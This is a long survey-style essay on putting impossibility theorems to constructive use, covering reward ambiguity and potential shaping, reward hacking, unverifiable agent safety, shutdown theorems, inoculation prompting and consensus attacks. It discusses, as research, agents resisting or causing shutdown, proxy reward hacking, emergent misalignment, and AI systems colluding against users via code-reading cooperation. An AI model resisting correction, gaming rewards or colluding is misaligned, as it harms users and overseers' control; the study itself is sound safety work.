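Researchers have also avoided the 2001 theorem by requiring less of an obfuscator. Indistinguishability obfuscation requires only that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed it from well-studied hardness assumptions. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues had already proved, in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (2014), that if this weaker kind of obfuscation exists, some stronger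 kinds cannot. For example, no obfuscator could then hide everything about a pseudorandom function from an attacker who holds certain extra information about its family.

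## Negative results in alignment theory put to constructive use

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, borrowed Löb's theorem from logic. The theorem keeps an agent from trusting its successor's proofs but lets two FairBots cooperate. The researchers have also proved several negative results about AI agents themselves. The one with the clearest constructive use concerns a limit on what behaviour reveals about goals.

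### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns to act by collecting rewards. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

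Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, so a system could use it to learn what people want by watching them. But in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Andrew Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the reward that is 0 everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

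A formula called potential shaping gives less trivial examples. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The new rewards can look very different from the old ones, but the optimal policies are the same. We can see why by adding up the extra rewards as the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.

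1. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
2. The second step adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
3. The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains.
4. If there are finitely many states, Φ(sₙ) cannot grow without limit, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. The extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀).

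The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of policies, and someone who watches an optimal agent cannot tell whether its reward is R or R′.

### Why shaping is safe

Designers had a practical reason to look for changes of this kind. A learner that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may take a long time to find one, so designers often add rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

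Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that do not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). An example with two states, A and B, shows the difference. At each step the agent can stay where it is or switch to the other state, and the discount factor γ is ½. The original reward is 1 for each step the agent stays in B and 0 otherwise. The last three rows give the total discounted reward for three plans that start in A.

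| | Original reward | Bonus of 6 for going from A to B | Shaping with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 12 | Shaping with Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | 0 | −12 | −1.5 |
| **Total:** go to B and stay there | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total:** keep switching | 0 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total:** never leave A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

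With the simple bonus, the best plan is to keep switching between the two states, the two-state version of riding in circles. Potential shaping can give the same bonus of 6 for going to B, but later deductions cancel it, so the best plan is still to go to B and stay.

In the last column, the potential of each state is the highest total the agent could originally earn from it. Klassen points out that this choice would make learning easy. In the example, every correct move now earns 0 and every mistake is penalized immediately, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. A designer who knew these totals would already have solved the problem, but a rough estimate can also help. Ng and colleagues tested the method on an agent crossing a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, where each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. They set the potential to minus the distance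 to the goal divided by 0.8, which approximates the total reward the agent can expect on the way there.

A poor estimate may slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best. Wiewiora gives an intuitive reason in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many learners keep a running estimate of each action's value in each state. Potential shaping leads to the same updates as starting those estimates at values based on the potential, so the potential works like a first guess that the learner corrects with experience.

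Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment responds to actions therefore has no other safe way to add rewards. Later methods, such as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), build on this result.

### The rest of the ambiguity

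*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows exactly what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function. An optimal policy leaves a lot undetermined because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. Someone who makes mistakes can reveal more. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an action falls exponentially, at a fixed rate, as the action gets worse, so the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is.

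Even with unlimited data from such a person, two sources of ambiguity remain: potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's average reward the same.

Moving reward between results is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to a good or a bad result with equal probability, and the true rewards are 10 and −10. A learner could swap these rewards without contradicting the data, because the average is 0 either way. If the action always led to the good result in a new environment, the learner would value it at −10 instead of 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, a reward that fits all the old data can give that action any value. Potential shaping does not cause this problem as long as the discount factor stays the same, because the cancellation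 works for every sequence of states, however likely.

Observing people in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Asking them to compare short pieces of behaviour can entirely remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, if their errors follow the Boltzmann pattern and there is enough data.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found that people's behaviour leaves their preferences ambiguous, and that watching them in more environments does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity. People don't plan perfectly, so explaining their behaviour requires both a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, since the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

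Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd explanations that are also very simple, so preferring simple explanations would not rule them out.

- The person wants nothing, and the planner ignores the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they are doing at every moment, and the planner picks whatever is most rewarding right now.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and the planner always picks the least rewarding action.

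Each of these explanations is only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter. A realistic account of human goals and biases would probably be longer. Another account of the same behaviour, with the reward reversed and a planner that minimizes it, would be about as long as the realistic one. The argument about length is only partly formal, because length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from observation. Their argument does not use potential shaping, so the constructive use of shaping is connected only to the older ambiguity.

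### How shaping does on the three tests

The same cancellation shows that an observer cannot tell R from R′ and that a designer can safely train an agent on R′. The ambiguity result remains true, and shaping depends on it. If optimal behaviour determined the reward, every change to the reward would change the optimal behaviour, and no added reward could be safe. Shaping also serves designers' goal of faster learning. Potential shaping therefore passes all three tests and counts as reuse for construction.

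The connection to the negative result is looser than with Löb's theorem, though. Ng and Russell didn't need potential shaping to show that behaviour doesn't determine the reward, since the zero reward fits any behaviour. It is essential only to the more precise theorem of Skalse and colleagues, where it is one of the two remaining sources of ambiguity.

The constructive use also came before the negative result. Ng, Harada and Russell published their result on shaping in 1999, a year before Ng and Russell's paper on degeneracy, although Russell had already noticed the ambiguity in 1998. Nobody seems to have found shaping by studying an impossibility proof.

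A later proposal brings shaping back to the problem of inferring rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is slow because common algorithms have to solve many ordinary reinforcement learning problems. In *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) suggest using potential shaping to make each one easier, which works because a shaped reward leads to the same optimal behaviour as the original. They describe this as a proof of concept.

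### Testing whether an agent is safe

If alignment is a nontrivial property of the function a program computes, Rice's theorem rules out a general test for it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a similar result directly from the halting problem. For any program P, one can build an agent that takes a catastrophic action if P halts and otherwise does nothing. A test that could tell, for every agent, whether it will ever misbehave would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe.

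Nayebi responds by checking only a limited number of steps. He states that a randomized algorithm can do this in polynomial time and that a zero-knowledge proof can convince an auditor of the result without revealing the agent's weights.

The claim about speed is worded too strongly, because a fast test can be expected to show only that misbehaviour is rare. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one whose probability of misbehaving within the limit is exactly zero. Sampling cannot reliably tell such an agent from one that misbehaves only if 100 coin flips all come up heads. A fast exact test would also solve 3-SAT, because one could build an agent that flips a coin for each variable and misbehaves exactly when the results satisfy every condition.

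Even with that correction, the response is an escape, because it drops the requirement that the test cover the agent's whole future. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows why Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a check with a time limit. Adding a delay longer than the limit to the start of a dangerous program doesn't change the function it computes, but the dangerous part now comes too late for the check to find it. The check can therefore give different answers for two programs that compute the same function, whereas Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on the function alone. Removing any of the constraints that make the check possible makes the problem undecidable again.

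Reusing the mechanism would require finding a use for the agent in the proof, whose future no general method can predict. The chicken rule comes close, since it protects an agent from misleading proofs by making the agent's choice unpredictable to its own formal system. Using undecidability to protect against an untrusted system would be harder, because undecidability, like worst-case hardness, guarantees only that every prediction method fails on some program. The program that needs protection may still be easy to predict.

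### Proxy rewards that cannot be hacked

Designers usually can't write down exactly what they want, so they train agents on a proxy reward. An agent that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward is reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

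This stops being true if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans only the attic, one day in ten. The first earns 1 a day by the true reward and 0 by the proxy, while the second earns 0.1 by both. The second robot therefore scores higher by the proxy, even though it does almost nothing.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. The proof is short when an agent may flip a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow.

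1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither treats all policies as equal. Then some policy is best by both, and another is worst by both.
2. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Both scores rise steadily with λ.
3. For any policy π, one value of λ gives a mixture with the same true score as π. Some value of λ, possibly a different one, gives a mixture with the same proxy score.
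4. If the two values differ, take a mixture halfway between them. It scores higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, so the rewards are hackable after all.
5. The two values are therefore equal for every policy, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

The theorem also holds when the policies are limited to those close to optimal, or to those that are nearly deterministic. However, its definition of hacking is very strict because it counts pairs of policies that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

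They recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimization. Limiting the policies avoids the impossibility theorem, which assumes a richer set, and they prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the set is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in the finite-set theorem by adding a condition that excludes some degenerate sets.

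Other researchers change the definition of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method rules out hacking in this less strict sense.

Staying close to a known policy can mean missing a better one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examined penalties for departing from a safe policy in four small grid environments, with ten training runs in each. The penalty had to be weak enough that the truly best policy scored above the safe one, but strong enough that the best policy also scored above one that hacked the reward. In many cases, no penalty met both conditions.

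*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reuses the mixing argument, but only to prove another negative result, which makes it a doubtful case under the third test. The result concerns agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. If policies may change over time, any two models either rank all policies identically, treat them all as equal, or disagree about which policy is better in at least one pair. The paper then avoids this result by tolerating small errors, and calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before larger errors become possible.

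The mixing argument might also have a constructive use. A designer could ask people which mixture of a very good and a very bad policy they consider as good as π, then calculate which mixture the proxy ranks equal to π. If the two mixtures differ, the proxy misranks π and the mixture halfway between them, and the designer could use that pair to correct the proxy. This would keep the theorem and its premises, but people would have to judge gambles between whole policies reliably, and whether they can is an empirical question.

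### Agents that accept shutdown

In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved several theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out six assumptions behind one of these theorems, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end. If such an agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, the theorem implies that it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause its own shutdown.

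A designer who wants neither result needs an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. Indifference isn't enough, because a small change in payoff turns it into a preference. Suppose an agent is indifferent between earning $10 with the button unpressed and earning $5 with it pressed. Since it prefers $11 to $10, by transitivity it also prefers $11 with the button unpressed to $5 with it pressed, so it will resist shutdown whenever it can earn the extra dollar.

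Thornley's solution is to give up completeness, the requirement that an agent, given any two options, either prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences can have no preference between the $10 and the $5, and still have none when the $10 becomes $11. In 2025 Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between event sequences of the same length, so that they have no preference about how long they run. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which an AI assistant has to interpret a person's instructions, including one to shut down.

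This is an escape, because the new agents lack the preference that the theorem requires. The proof therefore does not establish that they will leave the button alone, and predicting what they do takes further assumptions. One could argue that the approach still partly reuses the proof. In the proof, agents act on their preferences between the final outcomes, and the designer relies on the same connection when expecting an agent without such a preference to leave the button alone.

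Nayebi avoids a related impossibility theorem by changing what the agent maximizes. He proves that no single reward signal can make an agent meet all five standard conditions for accepting human correction in a broad class of environments where the agent can overwrite its own reward signal with a higher constant value. The conditions include shutting down when asked and neither preventing nor causing shutdown.

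His alternative gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The design still adds the scores into one weighted sum, but the weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot compensate for a failure to wait. The agent maximizes fixed functions of what has happened instead of a signal it can overwrite.

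Nayebi's positive result does not count as reuse of his negative result, because the two proofs rest on different steps. The negative result compares the values of actions such as shutting down and tampering with the reward, while the positive result depends on the gaps between the weights. The two are similar in that the single-mindedness that leads an ordinary agent to resist shutdown would lead the agent in the positive result to protect its off switch.

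### An empirical parallel: inoculation prompting

A training technique for language models similarly uses an unwanted tendency to counteract that same tendency, although no impossibility theorem is involved. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code could also become malicious in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect depended on how the model could interpret the training examples. Training on the same code did not cause it when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

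*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses this sensitivity to context to limit the damage. During training on insecure code, the researchers add a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that reads, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then test the model without it. The idea is that the model learns to be malicious only when told to be.

| System prompt during the test | Emergent misalignment in the inoculated models |
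|---|---|
| None | No |
| A helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No |
| "You are malicious" or "You are evil" | Yes, relatively easy to elicit |
| "You write insecure code" | Yes, to some degree |
| "You write secure code" | Yes |

The models have therefore still learned the unwanted trait, and inoculation only makes it rare by default. The last row is the most worrying for ordinary use, because a user could easily ask for secure code without meaning to bring out malicious behaviour.

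## When an impossibility proof contains something that can be reused

Among alignment theory's negative results, only the ambiguity of rewards has a clear constructive use so far. The case for expecting others is a general argument with four premises.

1. A proof that no X exists is a procedure that takes any candidate X and exhibits its failure.
2. Someone can run this procedure outside the proof, on candidates that really exist.
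3. Somebody wants what it produces.
4. The assumptions of the mathematical model hold where people use the procedure.

If a theorem meets all four, its proof contains something worth reusing. The argument leaves open how many theorems do.

### From a contradiction to a failure

A proof of negation shows that a statement is false by assuming it and deriving an absurdity. Bauer (2010), in *Proof of negation and proof by contradiction*, complains that mathematicians confuse this with proof by contradiction, which shows that a statement is true by assuming it is false and deriving an absurdity. Proof by contradiction needs the law of excluded middle to get from "not false" to "true". Constructive logic, in which a proof that something exists has to supply an example, does not accept that law in general. But "no X exists" is a negative statement, so constructive mathematicians accept a proof of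 negation for it.

In constructive logic, a proof of "not A" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of an absurdity. This supports the idea that an impossibility proof is a procedure, but only in a weak sense. The procedure's input is a candidate together with a proof that it meets every condition. No such input exists, so nobody can run the procedure.

Bauer's example is the proof that √2 is not a fraction. Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even and we can write a = 2c. This gives 2c² = b², so b is even too, and a/b was not in lowest terms. No actual fraction satisfies the first equation (for 7/5, it would require 49 = 50), so the later steps never apply to one.

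With a small addition, the result also gives a minimum distance between √2 and any fraction a/b. The whole numbers a² and 2b² are never equal, so they differ by at least 1, and some algebra then shows that a/b is more than 1/(4b²) away from √2. For 7/5, the guaranteed gap is 0.01 and the actual gap is about 0.014. Bauer points out that showing that two real numbers lie apart is constructively stronger than showing that they are not equal.

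Logicians have occasionally distinguished a refutation that derives a contradiction from one that exhibits a counterexample, a distinction that nLab traces to David Nelson's work of 1949. The difference matters most when the failure is itself something that has to exist, such as a bad run of a protocol. According to nLab's *proof by contradiction*, proving by contradiction alone that an object exists gives no means of constructing it.

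Terence Tao has written three essays on a large family of impossibility proofs, which he calls the "no self-defeating object" argument. As DRMacIver (2018) summarizes it, an object that defeated all objects would also defeat itself, so it cannot exist. For example, a largest number would have to be at least one more than itself. Tao's second essay explains that one can almost always restate such an argument as "every object is defeated by some other object". For any number n, n + 1 is larger. The restated version no longer needs an impossible input, because it takes an ordinary number and gives back another.

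The diagonal argument already has this form, since it takes any list and returns a row missing from it. So does the halting proof, which takes any proposed halting decider and returns a case it gets wrong. For theorems like these, the first two premises take almost no extra work to establish.

### Computing a run that never decides

The consensus theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson is a harder case. Its usual proof describes a run in which the computers exchange messages forever without deciding, because they always move to another state from which both decisions are still possible. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) presents a proof of this kind and calls it non-constructive, because it shows only that an endless run must exist. Choosing the next state would require knowing how every possible continuation turns out.

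Constable (2011), in *Effectively Nonblocking Consensus Procedures Can Execute Forever*, showed how to compute the endless run. The usual proof starts from a protocol that always terminates, and no such protocol exists. Constable instead assumes that from any reachable state, whichever computer has stopped, a program can find a way for the others to reach a decision. Real protocols can meet this assumption, and a constructive proof that a protocol never gets stuck supplies the program automatically.

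To find a starting state, Constable gives every computer a 0 and then changes the inputs to 1, one computer at a time. The program finds only 0 decisions at the beginning of this sequence and only 1 decisions at the end, so at some state it first finds a 1 decision. C is the computer whose input was just changed to reach that state. Before the change, the program finds a run without C that decides 0. That run does not depend on C's input, so it is still possible after the change, and the state can lead to either decision.

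The algorithm then takes the computers in turn. For each one, it searches back along a run it has already found until it reaches a state from which the others could still decide either way without that computer. It lets that computer take its next step, then moves on to the next computer. Both decisions stay possible because the others can continue as if that computer's messages were slow. In the resulting run, no computer crashes and all keep working, but none ever decides. The algorithm can compute the nth step of this run for any n.

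The original theorem follows as a corollary, and Constable remarks that the corollary yields a contradiction rather than an infinite execution. The corollary applies the algorithm to a protocol that always terminates, which the theorem rules out, so the algorithm has nothing to run on. His method, which he calls "refactoring," is to find the weaker property that the proof uses and state it separately, so that the proof applies to things that exist.

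Gafni and Losa do the same with a simpler proof in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20* (2023). The computers in their network work in rounds, and in each round an adversary may block some or all of one computer's messages. They show that this network is equivalent to the original one for problems like consensus. They then replace consensus with an easier, solvable problem, in which the computers must reach a decision only when, from some round on, either all messages arrive or the same computer's messages are all blocked in every round.

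A state is sensitive if, for some computer C, the decision when all further messages arrive differs from the decision when C sends nothing more. No computer has decided yet in a sensitive state, since otherwise two computers could end up with different values. The adversary can always get from one sensitive state to another in one round.

1. Suppose the decision is 0 if all messages arrive and 1 if C stays silent. Block all of C's messages for one round.
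2. If the decision would now be 0 with all further messages arriving, the new state is sensitive, because C's continued silence still leads to 1.
3. Otherwise the decision has changed to 1. Go back to the start of the round, let all of C's messages arrive, and then block them for one more recipient at a time. At some point, blocking C's message to a single computer D changes the decision from 0 to 1.
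4. The states just before and after that change differ only in what D knows. If D stays silent from then on, the others reach the same decision in both. In one of the two states, that is not the decision they would reach with all messages arriving, so that state is sensitive.

The adversary can check each case by simulation, since the easier problem guarantees a decision in all of them. Gafni and Losa also had to find a starting state. Like Constable, they found it by changing inputs one at a time.

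The word "constructive" doesn't reliably indicate that an impossibility proof contains something reusable. *A constructive proof for FLP* (Bisping, Brodmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify Hagen Völzer's proof of the same title. Constable notes that Völzer identifies the endless run but gives no effective method for building it.

### A theorem that step-by-step proofs cannot reach

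Set agreement is an easier task than consensus. In one version, each computer starts with 0, 1 or 2 and must output a value that some computer started with, and the group may output at most two different values. With three or more computers, no deterministic protocol for an asynchronous network can guarantee this if any number of them may crash. The known proofs consider all the possible final states together and show that one of them contains three different outputs, without constructing the run that leads to it.

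*Why Extension-Based Proofs Fail* (Alistarh, Aspnes and colleagues, 2020) proves that no step-by-step proof can establish this result in one standard model of shared memory. The paper treats a proof as a game between a prover and a protocol. The prover may ask what state a given step leads to, or whether some group of computers can reach a given output. After finitely many questions, it must commit to the first steps of the run it is building and continue from there. The prover wins if it finds a wrong output or can keep going forever.

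For consensus, the prover can always win. It is allowed to ask which outputs are reachable, a question that Constable's algorithm has to avoid. For set agreement, an adversary can beat any prover by making up the protocol during the game. Until the prover commits to a run's first steps, the adversary keeps errors out of every state the prover has examined. It then fills in the rest of the protocol so that every run beginning with those steps ends correctly. Since set agreement is impossible, the protocol must go wrong somewhere, but only in runs that the prover has already given up. *Colorless Tasks and Extension-Based Proofs* (2023) reports that Brusse and Ellen later used reductions to extend this limit to several other problems.

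A prover that never had to commit could win by trying every run, but Alistarh and colleagues exclude this strategy as contrary to the spirit of such proofs. Exhaustive search will find an error in any set-agreement protocol that always finishes, so a procedure can exhibit the failure even here. But the search depends only on the theorem being true, and any other proof would justify it equally well, so it fails the first test for reuse.

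For some tasks, a program can find the impossibility proof. *One Step Forward, One Step Back* (Attiya, Fraigniaud and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks with at most two different inputs and two different outputs in any run, such as consensus on 0 or 1, and algorithms that ignore which computer holds which value. It transforms each task into another that takes one round less to solve, and repeats this until the task stops changing. If the computers cannot solve the final task without communicating, the original task is impossible, and a program can turn the calculation into a proof like that of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. The same transformation fails for set agreement.

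### Who wants the output

Constable's algorithm is most obviously useful to an attacker. Someone who controls when messages arrive could follow the computed run and stop a protocol from ever deciding. Constable calls this an "undefeatable attacker" and says it exists for a provably correct protocol "because it is provably correct", since the proof of correctness supplies the program that the attack relies on. He adds that the attack is feasible in practice on certain kinds of networks. A related output might help protocol designers, who already look for states in which one crash would leave the other computers stuck. Constable suggests that a constructive proof could find such states for them.

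The attack works only where the theorem's assumptions hold. Harvard's *Failure detectors* explains that large services reach consensus despite the theorem because its model is so strict, with deterministic servers that have no clock and no source of randomness. According to Brooker (2014), impossibility proofs have prompted research into the smallest changes to a model that get around them, and his favourite example is Ben-Or's coin-flipping protocol of 1983. An attacker cannot compute a run of such a protocol in advance because the run depends on future coin flips.

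Researchers also use the argument about undecided states to prove more impossibility theorems. *Pending Conflicts Make Progress Impossible* (2026) adapts it to show that three or more processes sharing memory cannot reach consensus under a different termination condition. Similarly, Alistarh and colleagues report that three researchers showed that no step-by-step proof could settle a related task, and that this result helped them find another kind of proof. These cases are again doubtful under the third test.

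### Forgotten failures and long delays

People remember the impossibility proofs that turned out to be useful, and nobody has counted the others. Researchers who look for a use and find none have little to publish. The failures on record are mostly proposals that were well known before they failed, such as Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's idea that hard computations could protect elections. Estimating a success rate would require a list of impossibility theorems chosen without regard to their uses. Brcic and Yampolskiy's collection of impossibility theorems relevant to AI might serve, but nobody seems to have checked it.

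A defender can reply that the four premises do not depend on a success rate, because one can check them for a single theorem. The most informative check is Constable's, which is to weaken the assumption that cannot be satisfied and see whether the proof still works. This reply is fair, but it does not help a researcher decide whether a year spent looking for a use is likely to produce one, so the objection still holds for that decision.

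Even the successes often took decades.

| Impossibility result | Year | Reuse | Year | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's diagonal argument | 1891 | Kleene's recursion theorem | 1938 | 47 |
| Ramsey's betting argument against incoherent beliefs | 1926 | Logical induction | 2016 | 90 |
| Undecidability of the halting problem | 1936 | The chicken rule | 2011 | 75 |
| Löb's theorem | 1955 | Nakano's "later" operator for recursive programs | 2000 | 45 |
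| Löb's theorem | 1955 | Published proof that FairBots cooperate | 2014 | 59 |
| No-cloning theorem | 1982 | Quantum key distribution | 1984 | 2 |
| Consensus theorem | 1982 | Constable's algorithm (first draft) | 2008 | 26 |
| Håstad's lower bound for parity | 1986 | Nisan and Wigderson's generator | 1988 | 2 |
| Razborov and Smolensky's circuit lower bounds | 1987 | Learning algorithm for the same circuits | 2016 | 29 |
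| Ambiguity of rewards | 1998 | Potential shaping | 1999 | 1 |
| Impossibility of obfuscation | 2001 | Bitansky and Paneth's zero-knowledge protocol | 2012 | 11 |

The median gap is 29 years, but it depends on the starting points chosen. The gap for the recursion theorem is only two years if measured from Turing's halting result instead of Cantor's argument.

Much of the delay came from waiting for a problem that the mechanism could solve. In 1955 nobody was asking whether programs that read each other's code could cooperate. McAfee and Howard raised that question in the 1980s. The learning algorithm of 2016 needed both Nisan and Wigderson's generator and the later work on natural proofs. Waiting for a problem does not explain every case, since the theorem about obfuscation and the problem of resettably sound zero-knowledge proofs both date from 2001, and connecting them took another eleven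 years.

AI may shorten such delays. Willison (2026) quotes Tao as saying in September that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it. But such efforts target problems that people have already stated, while reuse begins when somebody notices that an old proof fits a new problem. Tao also fears that researchers now have a reason not to share promising directions, which would make such connections harder to notice.

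Another objection is that the mechanism can be used for harm. Attackers can use Constable's algorithm to block consensus, and the proof that makes two FairBots cooperate would also let two AI systems collude against their users. Sometimes the analysis suggests a defence. The theorem's premises point to coin flips, which defeat the attack on consensus. Collusion is harder to prevent, because stopping the programs from reading each other's code would also prevent the cooperation that people want.

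### Idealized agents and real systems

In alignment theory, the premise about the model's assumptions is the most disputed. Many of the field's negative results concern idealized agents with perfect logic or unlimited computing time, and researchers disagree about whether these results can guide work on real systems.

MIRI, where much of this theory began, has defended idealization as a way to find out what one does not understand. Nate Soares illustrated this in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play it perfectly, and engineers then spent decades making the idea practical. Soares argued that someone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is still confused about the problem.

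In a 2018 update on MIRI's research, Soares called the goal "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but does not confuse an ordinary student today, thanks to concepts that Cantor and others worked out. On this view, a theorem about idealized agents can be valuable for its concepts even if nobody ever builds such an agent. This benefit differs from reuse, which requires running the mechanism on a real system.

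Richard Ngo questioned the assumption behind this work in *Realism about rationality* (2018). He thought that many people in the field treated rationality and intelligence as if they were like momentum, which has an exact definition and obeys simple laws. He suspected that they are more like an organism's evolutionary fitness, a useful idea that no simple equation captures. If he is right, there may be no simple theory of ideal reasoning for real minds to approximate. In a 2020 discussion of the essay, Rohin Shah said that a theory has to be very precise before engineers can build several layers of further work on it, and he doubted that theories of rationality would be precise enough.

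These doubts affect some of the theorems more than others. Potential shaping preserves the best policy whether the learner is a lookup table or a neural network nobody understands. The Löbian obstacle applies only to agents that act on proofs, and today's leading AI systems do not work that way. Thornley's shutdown theorems lie in between, because it is an empirical question how far a trained system's preferences are transitive or complete.

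In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, was leaving to continue the work independently. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. They were judging how long the research would take, not conceding that the theory was about the wrong objects. Ngo, meanwhile, has since begun to look for a general theory himself. In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), he finds expected-utility maximization inadequate as an account of agents and sketches an alternative that treats an agent as a coalition of smaller ones.
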